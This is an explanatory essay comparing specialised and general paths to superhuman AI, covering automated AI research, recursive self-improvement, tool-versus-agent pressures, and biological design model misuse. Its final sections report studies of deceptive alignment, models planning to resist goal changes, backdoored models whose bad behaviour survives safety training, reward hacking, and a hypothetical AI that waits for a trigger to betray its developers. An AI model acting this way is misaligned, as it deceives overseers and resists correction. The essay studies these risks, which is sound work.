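| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | November 2027 |
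| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, far better than the best human | December 2027 |

In the scenario, AI becomes superhuman across a broad range of tasks only at the end, through AI research. But the coder is developed from today's language models and has the same broad pre-training. It is specialised only in the sense that it outperforms people at a narrow range of tasks.

### Choosing what to work on

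The main objection is that a superhuman coder may not be a good researcher. It can run more experiments, but somebody still has to decide which ones to run, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea.

These choices may need broad judgement. A researcher deciding whether to spend six months on a new network design might draw on mathematics, hardware quirks, rival laboratories' results and a sense of what customers want. Such decisions are also rare, and it takes a long time to learn whether they were right, so there are few examples to train on, as Ngo described for chief executives. If his argument holds here too, developers would need a broadly competent system before they could automate research.

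Researchers have long expected coming up with ideas to be difficult to automate. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) still lists choosing problems and recognising dead ends among the things people do better than AI.

Anthropic replies, first, that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Its second reply is that judgement may be an ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The first reply gives enough reason to expect a period of faster progress, but it doesn't show that incremental work can reach superintelligence without another idea as important as the transformer.

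Some evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher. The improvement between models is more informative, although it depends on verdicts from a Claude model.

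In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0 per cent matched the weak supervisor's performance, and 100 per cent matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 in computing costs. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

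Agents have done worse without a score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the one question the researchers also gave it. The study covered only two papers, and stronger models have since appeared, but the results fit the objection because the agents had to decide for themselves what would make a convincing answer.

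### What the laboratories have measured

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model succeeds at half of the time. Most of the tasks involve software. According to Anthropic, time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before that.

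Anthropic has also published figures on its own work, most recently in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of a leading Claude model | about 4 minutes (March 2024) | at least 16 hours (Mythos Preview, 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
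| Average speed-up Claude achieved on a small training program | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

METR considers measured time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so "at least 16 hours" could mean 20 hours or several days. A longer horizon wouldn't settle the argument about judgement, because even a two-week coding task can have a goal set by someone else.

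The training-program result is the clearest case of superhuman skill. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. But the goal, the starting code and the measure of success were fixed in advance, conditions that are ideal for a specialised system.

Code output is harder to interpret. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must still have at least doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree.

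Anthropic's staff give a higher estimate. In a March poll of 130 people, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such polls warrant caution. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

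According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means level AL4 on a scale that Epoch AI developed and Anthropic uses. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3 by August, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check the 26 per cent figure.

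OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that the agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

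All these systems are general models. The Claude models that write Anthropic's code can also discuss contracts or summarise a novel. The measurements therefore support the version of automated AI research in which developers build a superhuman research skill on a general model. They provide almost no evidence about Drexler's version, in which separate specialised systems do the research.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

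More AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in AI. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. By September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and an outside assessment in November put it higher.

That assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) summarised it as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR says that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase.

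According to thezvi, this puts Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who described attached and integrated skills, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

The estimate is hard to check, partly because it depends in part on models that Anthropic has not released. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's own figures, because METR saw the redacted material before reaching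 its conclusions.

### When improvements compound

A faster pace can level off. An intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to lead to a larger one. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before:

| r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 44.6 |
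| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 51.6 | 259.6 |

When r is 0.8, the total stays below 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 points, however many rounds there are. When r is 1.2, the gains keep growing as long as r remains at 1.2.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition for real AI development. Progress in AI accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if:

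return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms, meaning that making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

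Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Cunningham and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, the Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold gain in productivity, although they think it is too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

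They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough and have almost no direct evidence for the term that matters most. An average over two years could also understate the current effect, because the share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running coding models reportedly rose a hundredfold in six months.

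METR's later estimate of a doubled pace does not by itself contradict them. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a "reproduction number", which compares how much each gain in AI adds to later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. He shows that a laboratory with enough chips and staff can progress quickly while this number is below 1. A laboratory whose number has just risen above 1 may accelerate little at first. Measuring one company could also miss the effect. If a gain at either of two similar laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further gain there and 0.4 times as much at the other, neither laboratory's own number exceeds 1, but their combined number is 1.1.

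The value of r can also change. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. The total falls by almost half, then barely falls further until AI improves the other stage too. Some improvements are also tightly limited. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that may end.

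Experiments need hardware as well as ideas. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, suggests that a superintelligent researcher might be only three times as productive as a person if progress depends on a steady series of small experiments, but a thousand times as productive if people routinely miss breakthroughs they could have found in existing data. The essay predicted that the transition would take years, if not decades. AI has since taken on far more of the research than it could then, but it is still unclear how much a brilliant researcher can do with a fixed supply of chips.

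The feedback condition includes only abilities useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow, as opposed to the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could therefore improve explosively at algorithms, programming and mathematics while progress stayed slow in work that is harder to check. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every field.

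The last step in *AI 2027*, from a superintelligent AI researcher to a system superhuman at every mental task, could take much longer than the month the scenario allows. But a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly make them better at almost everything. The specialised route to superintelligence depends on a discovery of this kind, or on many smaller ones that carry over to other fields.

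### Forecasts and the meaning of "general"

Forecasts are weaker evidence than these measurements because they are judgements about events nobody has seen, and many forecasters rely on the same few trends. Forecasters also use very different definitions.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland publish forecasts through the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One of their milestones is an automated coder, which could do all the coding at a leading AI company. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

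| Forecaster and date | What AI has to do | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | All the coding at a leading AI company | about 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | about 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a short list of tests, including a mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including a long conversation with expert judges and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
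| FRI experts, spring 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The FRI dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance. The two Metaculus questions show the effect of the definition most clearly, because both appeared on the same site and each drew nearly 2,000 forecasters. The harder tests, including one that requires a robot, make the forecast date about four years later.

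Forecasters also disagree about AI research itself. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters whether growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark has inside knowledge but a stake in the company. FRI thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

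The order of events also depends on the definition of general AI. If "general" means roughly as good as a median skilled adult at most mental tasks, general AI seems to have arrived already, before any superhuman AI researcher. Under FRI's standard, AI must become highly capable at AI research before it counts as general, or at the same time, because the standard's list of occupations includes AI researcher. So a forecaster who expects automated research in 2030 and general AI in 2050 may be describing a general-first path, in which models become broadly competent, then superhuman at AI research, and later superhuman at everything else.

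## Risks if superhuman specialised systems come first

Superhuman specialised systems could be dangerous in fields besides AI research, such as protein design, share trading and military planning. Some writers worry that such a system could turn into a general agent, either by itself or because people want it to. Others worry that somebody could use it to cause a disaster or to gain power over everyone else.

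### Whether AlphaZero could acquire new goals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that software that searches powerfully enough for solutions could begin to behave purposefully without anyone having planned it. Jebari and Lundborg (2019) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a specialised system can't become a general agent just by getting better at its job.

Jebari and Lundborg start from a standard philosophical account in which an agent acts on beliefs and desires. A belief represents how the world is, and to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. More accurate beliefs therefore help an agent satisfy the desires it has, but don't give it any desires. The account doesn't require consciousness. They apply it even to a thermostat, because they think it is reasonable to speak of beliefs and desires whenever doing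 so helps predict behaviour.

A desire is called productive if it can direct behaviour in many kinds of situation. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it creates a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, and would create a different desire in another place. AlphaZero's desire is to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, which can produce a desire to move a particular pawn, but not much else. If AlphaZero instead wanted to win chess matches, then given the right beliefs it would try to persuade people to play against it.

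Jebari and Lundborg then argue as follows:

1. A general agent needs productive desires.
2. Observing the world can correct a belief, but it can't supply a desire. A new desire has to come from an existing one or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A desire limited to one field can produce only desires that serve it, so it can't produce a more productive one.
4. A specialised system will therefore remain specialised, however much it learns, unless something outside it intervenes.

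One possible counterexample is a hypothetical machine called Iron Ore AI. It seems specialised because it is not very intelligent and only makes pig iron from iron ore. But its goal concerns the real world and gives rise to many other goals. As the machine learns more, it finds that greater intelligence would help it make iron, that there is ore under people's homes, and that people resist being moved. It then starts to plan against their resistance.

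Jebari and Lundborg answer that Iron Ore AI was always a general agent, like a dog, and looked specialised only because its intelligence was low. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, though they don't defend this in detail. They also think people imagine the danger in existing machines by attributing broad goals to them. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, describes a program that earns points for saving sheep in a maze and learns to avoid a wolf, apparently out of self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the program has only learned which moves score well in that maze and would not avoid a different predator.

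### Ngo's reply

Ngo agrees that agency and intelligence are different, but he has two main objections. The first is that the journal version of the paper (2020) misquotes Legg and Hutter's definition, making intelligence the ability to achieve "its goals" in many environments. The original covers goals in general, which rules out calling AlphaZero superintelligent. With "its" added, a rock whose goal was to behave like a rock could count as superintelligent. Ngo is right about this, but the mistake barely weakens the main argument, which depends on desires. The 2019 version makes the same argument without citing Legg and Hutter.

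His second objection is more serious. If every desire came from an earlier one, no AI could acquire its first. A program that learns to play StarCraft starts training with no desires and ends with something like a desire to win. Training produced that desire without the program reasoning its way to it, and further training in more complex environments could produce broader goals in the same way.

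Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influence, so they could accept all of this. But Ngo points out that the line between inside and outside is arbitrary. We can describe the player and its training algorithm as two separate things or as a single agent with two parts. On the second description, the agent might develop general agency from within, which Jebari and Lundborg say can't happen.

Jebari and Lundborg's third step has a further problem. A collector who wants only one rare stamp may come to want money, and a desire for money can direct behaviour in many situations. They could reply that wanting a real stamp was already a productive desire. But then the argument is reassuring only if we can tell whether a system's goal is limited to its own small field or refers to the wider world, and developers can't determine this simply by inspecting a trained network.

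The defensible claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Training AlphaZero longer on chess alone gives it no way to acquire other goals, and nobody has seen a chess engine develop one. Ngo's reply shows that whether a system acquires other goals depends on how developers train it, and superhuman skill alone does not make this more or less likely. A developer who extends a trading program's training to hiring, negotiation and lobbying could produce a general agent without intending to.

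### Why people might turn tools into agents

People may also want specialised systems to act autonomously. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would carry out the best plan itself.

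Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tool AIs will lose out to agent AIs for two reasons, one of which is economic. Suppose a trading program and the person who checks its decisions each take half a second. Even an infinitely fast program would only halve the total time, so the better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

People who work with these systems may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

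The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. AlphaGo became superhuman only after it began playing games as well as studying human ones, because playing let it try positions that no person had reached. Similarly, a system that chooses its own experiments can learn more from the same number of them. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only report its answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It is also about performance, and a company might accept worse performance for safety.

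*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, suggests that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks a planning program how best to use their resources, those resources include the program, so the best plan may be to let it act. Somebody would still have to accept the plan, but many people probably would. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI companies are already trying to turn their systems into agents because users want them to.

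Coding agents are a clear example of the economic pressure to build systems that act. But Gwern's argument concerns whether a system acts, which is separate from how many things it can do. Playing against itself made AlphaGo better at Go but no better at trading shares. This pressure could therefore produce an economy of specialised agents, each acting within a small field. Drexler expects something close to this, since the AI services he describes can act as long as their tasks and resources are limited.

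There is also a case that most of the intelligence will stay in tools. Pre-training took nearly all of the computing power used to train GPT-3.5-era chatbots, and the same pre-trained model could be used with many different controls, only some of which let it act. This description fit better in 2023 than it does now, because developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. Gwern himself found it striking that GPT-3 could imitate agents so well after learning only to predict text, which suggests that a broad tool may contain much of what an agent needs.

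Gwern accepts that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to agents in some fields. Where mistakes do little harm and speed is valuable, it is hard to see what would stop that move.

### Connecting several specialists

Several specialised systems might be dangerous together even if each was fairly safe alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general agents and specialised biological tools can together create risks that are not apparent when evaluators test them separately.

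Many biological tools are hard to use because someone has to choose the right tool for the problem, prepare the data, interpret the results and pass them on to the next tool. A general agent could do much of this. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent tests in which agents could choose and operate some of these tools, and it expects agents to manage longer sequences of work soon. It also warns that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may get around them.

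In this case the dangerous combination depends on a general model, as Ngo's criticism of Drexler would lead us to expect. If specialised systems became superhuman before any system was broadly competent, people would have to connect them themselves, or engineers would have to write fixed software for each combination, which would be slower and require more expertise. The danger is therefore much greater on the path AI has taken, in which strong specialised systems and general models exist at the same time.

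Specialised and general systems are also becoming harder to separate. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in drug development. Anthropic has withheld such abilities from the general release of its most capable model.

### Misuse of biological design models

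A specialised system can help someone do harm without having goals of its own. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a hostile expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that was good only at biology. The article says that other dangers, such as people losing control of AI, do depend on general systems, but it predicts that the first threats to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

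How serious this is depends on what a model adds to what the expert could already do. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of American scientists, judged this separately for three kinds of work:

| Possible misuse | What specialised tools could do, as assessed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing single molecules, such as toxins | Already possible, but the harm would probably be local |
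| Making an existing disease agent more harmful | They might predict a few relevant features, but too little data existed for more |
| Designing a new virus | Not possible, and no suitable data were known to exist |

The differences come mostly from how much data is available. AlphaFold could learn from the measured structures of about 200,000 proteins, but researchers had nothing comparable on how viruses spread or cause disease. The committee therefore recommended watching for new datasets, which would give early warning of new abilities.

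Part of the assessment soon needed updating. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that scientists at the Arc Institute in California had used Evo, a model trained on DNA instead of text, to design the complete genomes of new viruses. They chose viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 285 designs they made and tested, 16 (about 6 per cent) worked, and some of the new viruses multiplied faster than the natural one they were based on.

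These results are still a long way from a designed pandemic. The new viruses closely resemble natural ones, and the protein chemist Oliver Crook, who was not involved, told The New York Times that they were not radically new. They were based on one of the best understood viruses, which has been studied for nearly a century, and nobody knows whether the model would succeed as often with other groups of viruses. But a specialised model with no understanding of ordinary language did design a working virus, which the committee had thought impossible with the tools of 2025.

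The Arc Institute team trained Evo without data on viruses that infect people or on similar viruses of other animals, plants and fungi. According to the newspaper, Evo therefore can't design a virus that threatens humans. However, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), a study of Evo 2, found signs that a model can regain some of the missing abilities. The model's predictions remained only modestly accurate, and the researchers did not think it posed a real-world threat.

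Access is another concern, because a developer can't reliably take back a model after publishing it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 13 received the highest rating for possible misuse and 15 more needed individual review. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) reports that 61.5 per cent of the high-risk tools are open source, which would be 8 of the 13. Only 3 per cent of a wider group of 375 tools had any safeguards.

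A high rating reflects what a tool might help someone do, not harm that anyone has caused with it. An AI-designed disease agent becomes dangerous only when somebody physically produces it, and the National Academies found that design tools do not necessarily make that easier. Many designs fail, as most of Evo's did. The same tools can also help researchers develop vaccines and detect outbreaks sooner.

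American policy now concentrates on the physical step. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), rules announced in July do not prohibit purely computational design unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. A policy of 5 November requires everyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check the customer and the order. Screening at this step is sensible because one check can cover designs from any model. It will need constant improvement, since screening based on known dangers may miss new designs.

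General models may matter more for misuse in the near term. Specialised tools are most useful to experts, and Harvard's Belfer Center considers the most immediate risk to be that language models and open tools together reduce the experience needed for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it substantially uncertain how much AI has increased the overall risk. Misuse is still the best-supported danger of a narrow-first path, because it doesn't require specialised systems to change in kind and the relevant models already exist, though their abilities are limited.

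### What one superhuman skill is worth

A state or company with a superhuman specialised system might use it to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Bostrom, as quoted by Gwern, says that an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, could give its operator such an advantage even if it worked as intended. A specialised system offers much less, because its owner can ask it about only one field.

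Chess is a test of how far skill in one field can go. The strongest engine, Stockfish, is rated about 3,700, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. With a gap of 818 points, Carlsen at his best would be expected to score less than one point in 100 games against Stockfish.

Stockfish nevertheless misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. In a fortress, one side has fewer pieces but has arranged them so that the other side can never break through. A human player can see that the extra pieces cannot help and that the game will be a draw. Stockfish counts the extra pieces and scores the position as a win for the side that has them. It corrects the score only when it searches far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends a game after 50 moves by each side without a capture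 or a pawn move.

This flaw has survived partly because it hardly matters. Fortresses are rare, and developers accept a change to Stockfish only if it does well in a long series of games between versions of the program. A commenter on the post explains that detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The post concludes that an AI could defeat humanity without being better at everything. Its chess example supports the more limited point that an opponent can't exploit a weakness without a way to reach the positions where it matters. A state at war has many more ways to avoid an enemy's strengths than a chess player, who can seldom force a fortress against Stockfish.

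A disadvantage in resources can also cancel out greater skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates how AlphaZero would fare against a grandmaster if it played without its queen. The essay puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. Losing the queen should lower AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1,500, far below a grandmaster's 2,500. The grandmaster would expect to score more than 99 per cent of the points.

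Nobody played this game for the essay, and the calculation is rough. It treats a queen as worth ten pawns instead of the usual nine, and assumes that each lost pawn lowers the rating by the same amount. Ratings from games between computers may also be a poor guide to results against people. AlphaZero would probably do better than the estimate in a fast game, because people make more mistakes when they have less time. Still, a large enough handicap must defeat it, because no player can win with only a king.

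The essay also says that AlphaZero mostly rediscovered familiar openings and principles, then applied them more consistently than people do. It predicts that a superintelligent designer of fusion power plants would be similarly limited by physics and the need for experiments. Commenters object that Go looks different. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't beat a careful child. In chess, a superhuman player wins with mostly recognisable ideas, and in Go, where there are more possibilities, the best programs have surprised experts much more. If this pattern continues, superhuman skill could be worth more in war or business than in chess.

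However, people do not gain power by excelling at a single task. If drug design takes one year out of ten, and trials and production take the other nine, a company whose AI can design a drug instantly saves only 10 per cent of the time. This is the arithmetic behind Gwern's economic argument, and it also limits the value of a single superhuman skill.

The lead must also last long enough to be useful. Rivals can copy a method, hire the people who developed it, or buy similar products. Because many leading tools in biology are open source, one company would struggle to keep an advantage there for long. That openness also makes the tools easier for criminals to obtain, so a policy that reduces one danger can increase the other.

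Superhuman ability in most single fields, such as drug design or weather forecasting, therefore seems unlikely to give its owner a decisive advantage. This is more plausible where success quickly leads to other abilities, as it might in AI research, or directly disables an opponent. For example, a system that could reliably locate every enemy nuclear submarine might upset the balance of power even if it could do nothing else. Its owner would still need weapons to act on the information and enough confidence in it to risk nuclear war.

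### Reasons for thinking this path is safer

One argument for specialised systems is that they can do only a few things. A chess program can't send emails, and a protein model can't hire anyone. This argument is well supported for systems that produce information for people to check, but these limits offer less protection as people stop checking. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow Google Maps without thinking that its directions change the traffic it predicts.

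Limited actions can still cause large losses when they are fast. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. The software only traded stocks and did not use advanced AI, but it placed orders too quickly for people to find the problem in time.

Specialised systems are also easier to test, at least when success has a clear measure. Developers can run a chess engine through millions of games and compare the results, and Waymo can count its crashes per million miles. But Stockfish's trouble with fortresses shows that a flaw can persist through enormous amounts of testing when the tests measure average performance. That flaw loses Stockfish an occasional half point, but in medicine or air traffic control a rare failure could be the most serious one.

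Systems that learn only from human examples can be particularly unreliable in unusual situations. Early Go networks of this kind sometimes failed against strategies so bad that no person would use them, because the human games they learned from contained no examples of the right response. In biology, evaluators may not know what to test for. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked The New York Times, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?"

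The third reason is that a specialised system doesn't have a broad model of the world. To deceive its developers, a system needs some representation of them and of what they might do. Bostrom describes a program that searches for a way to meet its goal and finds a plan to acquire more computers and get rid of anyone who might interrupt it. A chess engine can't find such a plan because it searches only chess moves. This is a strong reason to expect that chess engines and protein models won't try to escape human control, and Jebari and Lundborg's argument supports it.

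Narrowness offers much less protection when a system is superhuman at trading, diplomacy or military strategy. These fields consist largely of predicting people and institutions, so a system would need to know a great deal about both to excel. Even Waymo's cars now depend on a general model to understand unusual scenes. The case for safety is therefore strongest for specialised systems whose work has least to do with people, and the protection is likely to shrink as developers build systems for broader and more valuable jobs.

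## Risks if general systems come first, and proposals to avoid generality

If training gives a general system a goal that its developers did not intend, the system may be able to pursue that goal wherever it can act, using what it knows about people, computers and money. A chess engine with an unintended goal could not do this because it can only play chess. The fear that people could lose control of AI rests mainly on the possibility of a system with both an unintended goal and broad competence.

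### Goals that carry over to new settings

A system can fail in an unfamiliar setting because it lacks the skill to cope, or because it skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. They describe an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required one key. The training levels had more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. On test levels with more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys, most of which it could not use, and a more capable agent might only have collected them faster.

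Ngo gives the example of a person who learns to want to be the most important person in their tribe, then discovers that there are a million other tribes. They might keep that goal, or come to want to be the most important person of all. Kokotajlo replied that both goals would have worked equally well in the past, so past success can't determine which one a person has. He suspects the broader goal is more likely because it is simpler. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, added that "generalise" here only means doing something in a new situation, whether or not it is the right thing.

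AI systems do sometimes learn the simpler and broader version of a goal. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. That result was good, so it shows that goals can broaden but not that they broaden in harmful ways. Ngo and colleagues expect some goals to broaden harmfully because training can reward the wrong thing. In one case, human judges watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp a ball, so it learned to hover between the ball and the camera. Training can also reward something that merely accompanies success. For example, many jobs require money or other resources, so a system might come to seek resources for their own sake.

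Even a harmless-sounding broad goal can give a system reasons to stay in operation, gain influence and prevent anyone from changing the goal. A system that only fetches coffee has these reasons until the coffee arrives, while a system whose goal covers the whole world and many years has them for much longer.

How far a goal widens probably depends on the details of training. Kokotajlo imagined repeatedly selecting an AI for accurate prediction while letting it act. After enough selection, he thought, it would take over the world and simplify it to keep its predictions accurate. Ngo objected that the AI would have to acquire the necessary motives and skills during training, when taking over the world was impossible. An AI with plenty of data and no rivals might never learn to do more than browse the web. It might also want to understand the world instead of predicting it, in which case it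 would have no reason to control anything.

A system that has a bad goal and plans far ahead could be difficult to correct. Suppose a system prefers action A, but training rewards action B. If it considers only the immediate result, it chooses A, scores badly, and training changes it until it chooses B. If it plans ahead and knows that it is in training, it can score perfectly by choosing B, keep its original preference, and switch to A when training ends. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

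Experiments have produced parts of this pattern. In their 2025 revision, Ngo and colleagues cite a study in which Claude models made plans to prevent training from changing their goals. In another study, researchers trained models to behave well during training and badly after a certain date. The bad behaviour often survived later safety training, especially in the largest models. Models trained on insecure code also became hostile in other contexts, which is further evidence that narrow training can have wide effects. These experiments were staged, so they don't show how often such behaviour would arise in ordinary development.

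### Supervising a system that relies on generalisation

Developers can reward or penalise only the behaviour they see. Ngo raised this problem with Christiano, who works on ways for people to judge AI behaviour on tasks too difficult for them to check alone. Ngo's extreme example was an AI trained in a simulated world until it could learn any real job almost immediately. Little that it did in the simulation would resemble running a company or advising a government, so developers couldn't easily say what good behaviour there would be. They would have to control how its behaviour carried over to the real world, and Ngo worried that they might not be able to.

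Christiano agreed that relying on generalisation with no further training would be bad. He hoped developers would continue training on real tasks and use an objective that discourages rare disasters, partly by simulating opportunities for the AI to betray them. Matthew Graves, another participant, thought such simulations could train out most obvious betrayals, unless the AI could reliably recognise the real world. For example, it could wait to betray its developers until it saw the factors of an enormous number that nobody has yet factorised. The developers could not put those factors into a simulation because they don't know them.

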